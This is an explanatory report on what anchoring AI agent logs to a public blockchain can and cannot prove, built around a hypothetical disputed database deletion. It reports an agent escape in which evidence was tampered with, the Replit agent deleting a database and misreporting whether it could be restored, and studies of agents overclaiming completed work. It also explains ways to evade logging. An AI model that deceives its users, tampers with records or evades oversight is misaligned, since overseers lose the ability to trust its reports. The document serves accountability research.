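# Public-ledger anchoring of AI logs: what it can and cannot verify

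## What anchoring an AI log means and what it could prove

Public-ledger anchoring means publishing a short fingerprint of some records on a blockchain anyone can read, so that someone who later receives the records can check whether they have changed. Researchers and vendors now propose it for the logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Agents send emails, make payments and edit files, and they sometimes delete things they shouldn't.

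The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system and usually holds its logs. The recorder is the software that writes down what the agent does. The verifier is anyone outside the operator who checks the log afterwards, such as an auditor, a customer, a regulator or a court. Verifiers did not see the agent act and often have little evidence besides the log.

The log belongs to a party with an interest in its contents. *Closing the AI Agent Accountability Gap with Blockchain* (Hepp, 2026) observes that any system able to write a log can also alter it. An administrator can remove an awkward line, and a storage fault or a routine clean-up of old files can accidentally lose one. Current agent software does little to prevent this. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them the program driving the agent was also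 the only writer of the record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that program, including the best three, whose logs allow additions but no deletions. A language model read the source code for this audit, and a second model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found only two approaches in its survey with any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection of the record.

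The agents themselves may interfere with the evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) starts from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records that the agents can change.

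Article 12 of the EU AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events in logs. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection or specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

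### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and ledgers

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a piece of data. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, illustrate this with SHA-256, a common procedure whose hashes are 64 characters long. The hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same data gets the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Two different files could share a hash, but finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts on average. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would have needed some 36 trillion years to find one.

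*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a digital signature as a cryptographic mark attached to a record. The signer makes the mark with a private key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check it. A valid signature can therefore be traced to a key. Connecting that key to a person requires other evidence, as Yaga and colleagues point out, and a person may have many keys.

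A timestamp ties data to a time. The "14:01" in an ordinary log entry comes from the operator's clock, and the operator can reset that clock or type in another time. A timestamp from outside the operator's control is more useful to a verifier. One long-standing source is a time-stamping authority (TSA), a trusted service that signs a hash together with the current time.

A public ledger is a blockchain that anyone can read and write to, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. Users submit transactions, and computers on the network group them into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old block breaks the links that follow. Many participants hold copies. Yaga and colleagues prefer to call such ledgers "tamper evident and tamper resistant" rather than use the enthusiasts' term, "immutable", partly because the network sometimes replaces its newest blocks with a competing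 set. Careful users therefore wait for several further blocks before they rely on a transaction.

To anchor a log, the operator computes its hash and publishes the hash in a transaction on the public ledger, while the log stays in private storage. A busy operator would commit a batch of records, called an epoch, under a single hash called a Merkle root. Months later, a verifier gets the log from the operator, hashes it again and compares the result with the hash on the ledger. If they match, the verifier has the same data that the operator committed to. This works only if the operator keeps the log and hands it over, because nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash.

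### A disputed deletion

In this hypothetical case, a supplier runs an AI agent that manages its customers' databases. At 14:03 the agent deletes one customer's database. The supplier's log records that an employee of the customer approved the deletion at 14:01, but the customer denies that the employee did. The supplier anchors its log once an hour, and the hash covering these minutes reaches the ledger at 15:00. The dispute goes to court, which appoints an expert to examine the log.

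Real agents have done much the same. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, while nobody was supposed to be changing the code.

The expert could be trying to settle any of six claims about the approval record, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Claim | What it means in the dispute |
|---|---|
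| The record existed by a given time | The approval entry was in the supplier's log by 15:00 |
| It has not changed since | The entry in front of the expert is the one the supplier anchored |
| It is the only version | The supplier did not also anchor a log of the same hour without the approval |
| It omits nothing | There was no further event, such as the employee withdrawing the approval at 14:02 |
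| It comes from the party named | The customer's employee gave the approval, rather than a colleague, the supplier's staff or the agent |
| It is true | At 14:01 the employee really did agree to the deletion of this database |

An anchor bears directly on the first two claims, but how much that helps the supplier depends on what the customer alleges. If the customer believes that the supplier added the approval the next morning, after the complaint arrived, the supplier can use the anchor to rebut this, because a log with a line added then would not match the hash from 15:00. The anchor is no use if the customer believes that an engineer at the supplier noticed the deletion at 14:05 and quickly typed in an approval marked 14:01, since the false entry was already in the log when the supplier computed the hash. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a follow-up to the black-box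 paper, states more generally that an external anchor supports the claim that a commitment existed no later than its inclusion in the ledger, but does not establish when the event behind it took place.

The supplier could have done better by anchoring the approval separately at 14:02, before letting the agent proceed. If the customer's own systems also recorded the deletion at 14:03, the expert would know that the approval entry came before the deletion and could rule out the story about the engineer. The expert still would not know whether the employee had anything to do with the entry.

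A matching hash does not prove that this log is the only version. The supplier could anchor a log with the approval from one ledger account and a log without it from another, then produce whichever helped its case. To rule this out, the expert has to know which account the supplier had declared as its own before the dispute began, and needs a rule for what counts if two entries cover the same hour.

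Auditing standards already distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event). Zhao proves that cryptography applied to the operator's own log cannot establish completeness, and the argument also applies to the database. If the employee approves at 14:01, there are two ways the afternoon could continue. In one, the employee does nothing more. In the other, the employee withdraws the approval at 14:02 and the supplier's recorder leaves this out. The log, its hash and its anchor are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer about completeness, and in one case that answer will be wrong. The proof assumes that the operator can leave out an action without disturbing any independent record, so a record that the operator does not write could reveal the omission. Here that might be the customer's own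 copy of the messages between the employee and the agent.

Anchoring the log does not prove that the employee named in it approved the deletion. The supplier's software put the name there, and the ledger transaction is signed with the supplier's key. Zhao discusses a similar case, also hypothetical, in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log holds a confirmation from the chat window under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission on file for that email. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy, provided the server's records are complete, and cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The supplier's evidence is just as weak if all it has is a click in its own chat window. A signature made with a key that only the employee controls, over a text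 naming the database and the deletion, would be much better evidence.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes signed receipts from the outside service that receives an agent's action, which in this case would be the company hosting the database. Such a receipt would support the claim that the deletion happened, which nobody disputes, but would be little help in verifying the approval. It also wouldn't show whether the expert has seen everything, because a log operator that holds twenty receipts and returns only ten can pass every cryptographic check on those ten.

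Anchoring cannot show that a log is true, because a ledger cannot check data from the outside world. Blockchain specialists call this the oracle problem. Dai and colleagues tested a similar problem on aider, a real coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and then made the program write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Anchoring would not have exposed the falsehoods, because they entered the records before hashing.

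### What the proponents promise

The research proposals make fairly modest claims. In Brömme's black-box paper, software captures an event, puts it into a standard format, hashes it and anchors the hash so that an auditor can verify the event later. The paper offers this as evidence that a record existed and has not changed, and explicitly excludes authorship, authorisation and truth. It reports no test of a working system, and it accepts that a timestamping service or another kind of append-only log could do a similar job under different trust assumptions. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype and claim a benefit more specific to public ledgers, that two organisations in a dispute can have the record checked without having agreed beforehand on an intermediary they both trust. They explicitly do not aim to show that the record is complete.

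The website of OriginStamp, a company founded by Hepp that sells blockchain timestamps, offers "mathematical proof of existence" for an agent's decision records through hashes on Bitcoin or Ethereum, and says that any later alteration becomes instantly detectable. This is essentially right for a record that the operator has anchored and kept. The page also says that "the agent's state at time T is provable", but a verifier can establish only that a file describing that state existed by time T, and the operator's own recorder wrote that file. Hepp's page does recommend a separate cryptographic identity for each agent and signed, time-limited permissions, which would help establish who approved what.

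Hepp also argues that a developer or operator cannot credibly dismiss an anchored record as a later fabrication, because the hash went onto the ledger before anyone knew of the incident. In the database case, the customer is the one who suspects fabrication, and the assumption about timing may well be wrong. The deletion happened at 14:03 and the log was anchored at 15:00, so the supplier had almost an hour to find out what its agent had done and falsify the log.

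## False entries in AI logs and the oracle problem

The engineer who types in an approval at 14:05 puts a false entry into the supplier's log, and the anchor at 15:00 preserves it. Blockchain developers faced the general version of this problem in 2011, when they first wanted Bitcoin transactions to depend on events outside the ledger.

### Where the oracle problem comes from

Caldarelli (2023), in *From Reality Keys to Oraclize*, traces the term "oracle" to Mike Hearn, one of the first Bitcoin developers. Hearn had started a wiki page about contracts that Bitcoin could enforce without a trusted intermediary. One example was a will that let a grandson collect some bitcoins after his grandfather died. Bitcoin nodes, the computers that check and store the ledger, cannot find out about a death, so on 25 July 2011 Hearn added that "as Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions, we must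 rely on an 'oracle'", meaning a server that would check the condition and sign the payment if it held. Gavin Andresen, another early developer, called using outside data "cheating", but conceded that all the really interesting contracts he could think of needed it.

An oracle is any person, sensor or program that supplies a ledger with information from outside, and the oracle problem is that the ledger cannot check that information. Yaga and colleagues give the example of someone who buys goods with cryptocurrency. The ledger records the payment, but a person or sensor has to report whether the seller shipped the goods, and the person may lie or the sensor may break. They add that other digital systems have the same weakness. A time-stamping authority that signs the hash of a false log is no more able than Bitcoin to detect that the log is false.

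*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that nodes can't look up outside information because every node has to repeat each computation and get the same result, and a query to an outside website can return different answers at different times. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, had already warned that nodes with access to changing outside data might disagree and split the chain.

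Many people who proposed new uses for blockchains paid little attention to the oracle problem. The same 2026 paper cites a review of 142 journal articles on blockchain applications, only 15% of which considered the role of oracles. The paper also reports that financial applications lost over $400 million in 2022 to 41 attacks that manipulated oracles. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) compares blockchain oracles with the one at Delphi and describes the problem as still mostly unsolved.

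For an AI log, the oracle is the recorder, together with the operator who runs it.

### Why a false log verifies as well as a true one

A ledger's nodes can reliably check transfers of its own coins. When Alice sends Bob a bitcoin, they check that an earlier transaction gave her the coin, that she has not already spent it, and that her signature matches the key that controls it. The information they need is all on the ledger or in the transaction. The coin exists only on the ledger, so nothing outside the ledger can contradict a record that Bob has it.

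Caldarelli (2024) explains in *Cool, But What About Oracles?* that blockchain nodes do not verify the truth of arbitrary data that users put on a chain. They verify only conditions on the input, such as payment of the fee. To the nodes, the hash of a supplier's log is just 64 meaningless characters. Caldarelli borrows the phrase "immutable garbage" for what a blockchain holds when people use it for purposes outside its scope.

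A verifier accepts a file if its hash equals the one on the ledger, regardless of what happened at 14:01. The log can contain the same line recording an approval whether the employee approved the deletion or the engineer invented the approval. The files in these two cases would be identical and have the same hash. As in Zhao's proof about completeness, no method that uses only the file and the ledger can tell the two cases apart.

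An honest supplier might also anchor a file without the approval, while a dishonest one anchors a file with it. The hashes would differ, but each would match its own file, and neither would show which file is accurate.

The anchor can still change what an expert should believe because it is timestamped. Suppose the expert initially assigns four explanations of the approval entry the made-up probabilities in the first column below. Suppose also that under each explanation, the supplier would have anchored the same entry as soon as it existed. A match then rules out every explanation in which somebody wrote the entry after the anchor, and the expert scales up the probabilities of the rest.

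| Explanation of the entry | Before any check | Log matches an anchor from 15:00 | Entry matches an anchor from 14:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee approved at 14:01 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| The agent invented the approval at 14:01 | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| An engineer typed it in at 14:05 | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| The supplier added it the next morning | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The supplier's case improves with each column, but a genuine approval remains exactly five times as likely as one the agent invented. No anchor can change that ratio, because the log would contain the same words, entered at the same minute, in either case.

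Adding nodes to the network would not help detect false entries, because nodes do not observe the events that the log describes. Each additional node repeats the same check on the same bytes of the supplier's transaction. Stronger consensus makes the anchor harder to remove or replace, whether the log is true or false.

More reporters could help if they were independent. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, describes Orisi, an early Bitcoin project that collected reports from several parties so that no single one could manipulate the answer. The reporters could still collude, and because they were anonymous, one person could pose as many. Later designs tried to make lying unprofitable, but they are complicated, and one of them, Truthcoin, dates from 2014 and was still in development in 2025. Market prices are fairly easy to verify because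 many people can see them and software can average them over time to soften a brief distortion. An employee's click in a supplier's chat window is harder to verify because hardly anyone can see it happen.

### The Replit deletion

A log can contain false entries even when its operator is honest. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which draws on Lemkin's posts, reports that on 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, which is a small automatic check of the code. The agent then deleted the live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

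When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to deleting the entire database without permission and named the command it had run, in a message quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. He added that backups existed and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

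If Replit had anchored this conversation as it took place, the agent's statements about the deletion and the backups would both have passed verification. Evidence from outside the conversation showed which statement was true. Replit confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin tested the restore function himself. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged even the agent's statement that it had deleted the database.

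### How often agents misreport their work

Coding agents often misreport their work in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real developer-agent conversations against the record of what the agent had done before each report. In 162 reports (37%), the record contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim is probably lower.

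Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, and found that 69% overstated success. In one case, a developer asked an agent to repair a database that was missing some tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

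In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks. They counted a file as covered if the model had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of these incomplete reviews, the final response either claimed full coverage or failed to disclose the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

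The rate of false claims depends heavily on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Among failed airline and retail tasks, 45–48% ended with the agent claiming success. One agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. Because most tasks succeeded, these false claims occurred in only 6% of all conversations. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and modify other agents, 13 of 33 modified agents made at least one claim that the system's logs, state or output contradicted.

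All four studies caught the misreports by comparing the agent's account with records of its actions or with the state of the system. A verifier can make the same kind of comparison if the operator anchors both the account and the action records. If the operator anchors only the account, the verifier can confirm that it has not changed since it was anchored, but there is still a substantial chance that it is wrong.

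### Other ways a log comes to be false

A recorder may log what the agent asked for but miss what happened. For example, an employee might approve the deletion of a test copy and the agent might request exactly that, but a wrong setting could send the command to the live database. A log of requests would show an approved deletion of a test copy, even though the command deleted live data. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by recording the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the resulting change in separate fields.

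Tools can supply bad data, and agents sometimes make up data that a tool failed to supply. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models call a tool that never returned a usable answer. They worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Under typical operator instructions, 14% of its responses were dishonest, which they defined as presenting a value that the tool's response could not support or giving a false reason for withholding one. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45% of the time when the tool reported "ok" with the value blacked out. Adding one instruction, to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering, cut the overall rate from 14% to 0.9%.

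A verifier with the tool's raw response can spot an invented value, but a plausible wrong response is harder to catch. For example, the supplier's agent might query a permissions service to check whether the customer has approved the deletion, and the service might return an outdated "yes" from last month. The log would accurately record that wrong response.

The operator may also write false entries. Brömme warns that whoever controls the logging pipeline could suppress a real exchange and anchor a harmless substitute. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly accept that once an attacker has taken over the machine that runs the agent, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards. Frequent anchoring protects more of the log from before the takeover, but the attacker can still invent new entries and anchor them on schedule. Agents have also tried to alter transcripts of their own work, so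 an operator could anchor false entries without knowing it.

Finally, the log may name the wrong model. The recorder copies the model's name from a settings file or from the provider's reply, so a supplier could promise customers a particular model, run a cheaper one, and leave the name unchanged. The record format of Bindschaedler and colleagues includes hashes of the agent's software and tools, but not of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are often stored on another company's servers.

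### Recording at the tool gateway

A tool gateway is software that all of an agent's tool calls pass through. A recorder placed there can copy each outgoing command and incoming response without relying on the agent's description of either.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full recorder adds little overhead. In tests on simulated workloads, it typically took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. On a small sample of 38 events from real coding tasks, it added about 14 microseconds per event. Any tool call over a network takes far longer than that.

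Somebody still has to compare the agent's account with the gateway's record, and software can do part of this. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and looks for evidence on each. On 419 reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Earlier models did badly at the related job of judging from a transcript whether an agent had completed its task. None of the five that Advani tested scored above 0.65, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success.

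Even a detailed record of actions leaves some claims unresolved. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims and could not classify 56 of them because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time.

The operator also owns the gateway and can tamper with it. Remote attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the software it is running, could make tampering harder. In the database dispute, an untampered gateway would record which command ran and which database it reached. But the approval arrived as a message from the supplier's chat window, so the gateway can record only that the message arrived.

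### Records from the other side

A counterparty record is a record of the same action kept by another party, such as a bank, cloud provider or website. Of the remedies here, it comes closest to solving the oracle problem because it comes from someone else who could observe the event.

The value of a digital signature depends on who signed. Caldarelli uses the example of a degree certificate signed by MIT. A forger could put a fake MIT certificate on a blockchain but could not sign it with MIT's key. The signature shows where the certificate came from, and people believe its contents because they trust MIT. A signature from an obscure company that the operator set up last month would be just as valid mathematically, but it would give people no reason to believe the signed record.

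For the disputed approval, the most useful records would come from the employee's side. Perhaps the customer's staff log in through an identity service that a third company runs. If the service has no record of a session for the employee at 14:01, the supplier's entry looks false. A recorded session would show only that the employee could have approved the deletion. A copy of the approval in the customer's own archive of outgoing messages would be much stronger evidence, because the customer has every reason to deny the approval. A missing copy would prove less, since the customer might have deleted it.

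The expert would need to check that the two records are independent. If the supplier's software emails a confirmation of each approval to the customer, a false approval will appear in both companies' files. The customer's copy shows only that the supplier sent the email.

Advani's results suggest that reporting may also be more honest when a second party can check the outcome. In simulated telecom tasks, where the customer could verify the state of the system, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. But telecom tasks may differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests before anyone draws a causal conclusion.

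A digital signature takes very little computation, but getting other companies to provide one is difficult. Caldarelli notes the same obstacle with API3, a project that gives organisations software for publishing their own data to blockchains. The software makes publishing easier, but organisations can still choose not to do it.

### Re-running the model and proving what it computed

A verifier can test whether the model named in the log produced the logged output by re-running that model on the logged instructions, messages and tool responses and comparing the outputs. If the supplier had used another model or inserted a sentence into the output, the new output would probably differ from the logged one.

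An exact match is hard to get. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the log has to include the random seed and the settings. Even then, small rounding differences between machines, or between busy and quiet periods on the same machine, can change which word the model picks. A verifier can instead calculate how likely the named model was to produce the logged words, and investigate if the likelihood is very low.

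Re-running the model to check a log takes at most about as much computation as the original run, and scoring an existing text usually takes less than generating a new one. Access is often the bigger problem, because the verifier needs the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn. Random spot checks can reduce the computation needed. If the supplier substituted a cheaper model in a fraction f of its runs, and each check reliably detects a substitution, then n checks will all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With substitutions in 5% of runs, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would help a customer enforce a contract, but a court concerned with a particular afternoon would need the runs from that afternoon to be repeated.

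A re-run cannot show whether the logged inputs are genuine, which limits its use in the database case. The engineer could create a false log that reproduces well by inserting a false approval into the conversation, running the model on the altered version until it issued the same deletion command, and logging the output.

A cryptographic proof of inference can give a similar assurance without requiring the provider to hand over the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For a given run, it turns the model's arithmetic into a very large system of equations and generates a proof that the committed weights, applied to the stated input, give the stated output. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the run. Generating the proof takes much more computation than the run, so operators would have reason to reserve such proofs for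 a few important decisions.

The proof shows which weights produced the output, provided the verifier knows which commitment belongs to the model named in the log. Like a re-run, it can't detect an invented approval in the input, because the computation is valid whether or not the approval is real. It also doesn't show that the agent's software acted on this output rather than another, so the expert would still need the gateway's record of the command.

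The supplier therefore needs evidence of the approval that it could not have produced alone, such as the employee's own signature. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend also logging the request that the approver saw. The gateway's record would show whether the command matched the signed text, and the hosting company could confirm which database disappeared. The expert would still have to ask the employee whether they had read the request before signing it and recognised the database from its name.

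## Actions that never reach the log

A log can mislead a court even if every entry is true. If the supplier's recorder leaves out the employee's withdrawal of the approval at 14:02, the log will still match its anchor.

Such a log has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the recorded events, but not completeness. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain.

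Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage, whether an action appears in the record at all, from fidelity, whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. An auditor can see when a logged database call is missing its query, but cannot tell from the log that an entire call was left out.

Ordinary software can also leave such gaps unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used program for driving coding agents, as released. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so these omissions did little harm, but the records looked complete.

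Reading a log carefully does little to reveal missing entries. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether records were faithful accounts of a run. One model called 7 of the 14 records with a deleted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of the 14 records with a deleted reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

### Bypassing, dropping and delaying

An action bypasses the recorder if it takes a route that the recorder doesn't cover. For example, an engineer might give the agent a database password while fixing a fault, and the agent might later use it to connect directly. The recorder doesn't detect the connection, so the connection gets no sequence number.

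Alternatively, the recorder may capture an event that disappears before the operator seals the batch. Suppose the approval is entry 41, the withdrawal 42 and the deletion 43. If a crash loses entry 42, the gap in the numbering reveals the loss. But an engineer who deliberately removes the withdrawal can renumber the deletion as 42 and recompute the hashes, which requires no secret. Until a hash or a copy of the entries leaves the supplier's control, outsiders have nothing to check the new numbering against.

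The operator can also delay anchoring until it knows which version it prefers. The supplier might leave the 15:00 batch open, receive the customer's complaint at 17:00, delete the withdrawal from the log and anchor the batch at 18:00. The numbering and hashes would look normal.

Some systems chain their batches, so each anchored hash also depends on the previous batch. This makes it harder to remove a batch later, but does little about events that were never logged.

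| What happened | Sequence numbers | Chained, anchored batches |
|---|---|---|
| The action bypassed the recorder | No sign | No sign |
| A crash lost an entry that already had a number | A gap | No sign |
| Somebody removed an entry before sealing and renumbered the rest | No sign | No sign |
| Somebody removed an entry after anchoring and renumbered the rest | No sign | The batch no longer matches its anchor |
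| Somebody removed a whole anchored batch | A gap | The next batch's link fails |
| The operator anchored late | No sign | A late time on the ledger, but no failed check |

Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose Agent Flight Recorder chains its batches in this way, name completeness as a non-goal. They guarantee the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but not that all events reach it. They reason that the recorder can't capture an action that bypasses the gateway, and that no one can detect an event suppressed within a batch from the log alone. They call this "a fundamental boundary of software-based audit". Zhao's proof implies that giving an outsider checkpoints of the log doesn't remove that boundary.

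Sequence numbers still help detect accidental losses. In Theodoro's simulations, an estimate based on a gateway's counter gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in 94% of trials when the logs lost records one at a time. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the interval contained the true number in only 0.2% of trials. A counter can't show losses at the end of a sequence, where no later number follows, so the method has to estimate them. The method failed in every trial when the logs lost records in blocks of twelve.

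### A draft standard for detectable omissions

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) sets a higher goal, requiring evidence of agents' actions to be "complete (omissions detectable)". It is an April 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. SCITT is a proposed IETF architecture for logging signed statements. The draft has little official standing, since Emirdag, who works for a company called VERIDIC, submitted it as an individual, and its first version was set to expire on 15 October 2026.

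Under the draft, every "material action" by an agent must produce exactly one record. Material actions include payments, contract changes, access to regulated data, and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo, so the database deletion would count. The operator gives each record a hash that depends on the previous record, signs it together with its sequence number, and sends the record to an evidence custodian, an independent company that keeps an append-only log. The custodian checks that the sequence number is next and that the hashes connect, then returns a signed receipt. A verifier who later finds a gap in the numbers must treat the check as failed.

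This would help in the database case. Once the custodian had entries 41 to 43, the supplier could not remove one and renumber the rest. If the supplier submitted each record promptly, it would also lose the hour before anchoring in which it could alter records.

But the numbers cover only the records that the operator creates. The draft lets either the operator's software or the custodian assign them. If the software does, it can discard an event and give its number to the next one. If the custodian assigns numbers on arrival, an event that never arrives gets no number. The draft argues that a gap would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker had compromised the software that captures events. That holds only if the event already had a number when the attacker suppressed it and the attacker couldn't reuse that number. The draft doesn't cover how the software captures events, so it can't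 ensure that every action reaches the software. The employee's withdrawal probably wouldn't need its own record, because it isn't an action by the agent.

A rule on timing also does not prevent late records. The custodian must reject any record that the operator captured more than 300 seconds before submission, but the operator's own software supplies the capture time. The rule requires only that the action come before the capture. At 14:40 an engineer could create a record of an action taken at 14:03, give 14:40 as the capture time, and pass the check.

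The draft explicitly assumes that the custodian is honest and has no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Under the draft's terms, the guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and custodian. If the operator and custodian collude, they can suppress evidence without anyone who relies on their receipts noticing.

A later draft that builds on this one, *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), pairs a permit with a closure record. If the operator has to log a permit before the action, an auditor who finds a permit without a closure can see that something is missing. An operator could still skip both records, unless the outside service refuses any action that lacks a logged permit.

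### One gateway with all the credentials

The best way to stop an agent from bypassing the log is to make the recorded route the only one that works. The agent gets no passwords or access keys. It sends each request to a gateway, which records it, adds the credential and forwards it to the tool. If the agent contacts a tool such as a database directly, the tool rejects the request because it has no credential. A firewall should also block all other network connections from the agent's machine, because some websites accept requests without a password.

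Dai and colleagues tested the network part of this by confining each run so that its only exit was a logging proxy. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs, but the runs lasted at most seven minutes and the researchers didn't ask the agents to escape. Agents in the OpenAI incident did get around their isolation. According to the investigation Brömme describes, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

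A gateway can also miss actions that pass through it. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run a script of many operations in a single call. The agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions, and the gateway logged each script as one call. An auditor could read the script but would have to infer which operations had run. It is better for the tool itself to report each operation.

The supplier would also have to stop its own staff from using spare credentials. The hosting company can help by listing every credential that can open the database and when each was last used. If the gateway's credential is the only one on the list, the expert has good reason to think the deletion went through the gateway.

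### Attesting the recorder

Remote attestation could show an outsider that the supplier has not modified the gateway to skip certain events. The gateway runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even the operating system should not be able to read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions that phones use similar hardware for fingerprint checks.

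When the gateway starts, the hardware computes a hash of the gateway's code. The customer sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and the hash. The number shows that the report is new, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer then compares the hash with that of a published recorder whose source code anyone can inspect. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that extends such reports to cover the agent's code, the models and the user's inputs.

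According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved versions, and trust in the manufacturer.

Attestation could also prevent renumbering. If the gateway signs each numbered entry with a key that never leaves the protected environment, the supplier cannot delete entry 42 and re-sign the later entries under new numbers to hide the gap. The supplier could still withhold the last entries, and the gateway couldn't number an action that bypassed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave an attested gateway to future work. They expect it to make bypassing harder, but they don't expect it to guarantee a complete log.

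The outsider also needs to know that the attested machine is the one doing the work. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection so that a user verified a legitimate server but sent data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A supplier might similarly show its customer an attested gateway while the agent used an ordinary one. The hosting company could prevent this by accepting only a credential that exists inside the attested gateway.

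Researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware in 2025 and 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap device attached to a server to interfere with protected programs on Intel and AMD platforms. They could forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX system. Such an attack requires physical access to the server, which a distant hacker rarely has but a supplier with its own machine room does. Attestation is therefore more convincing if the gateway runs in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the dispute.

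### A fixed anchoring schedule

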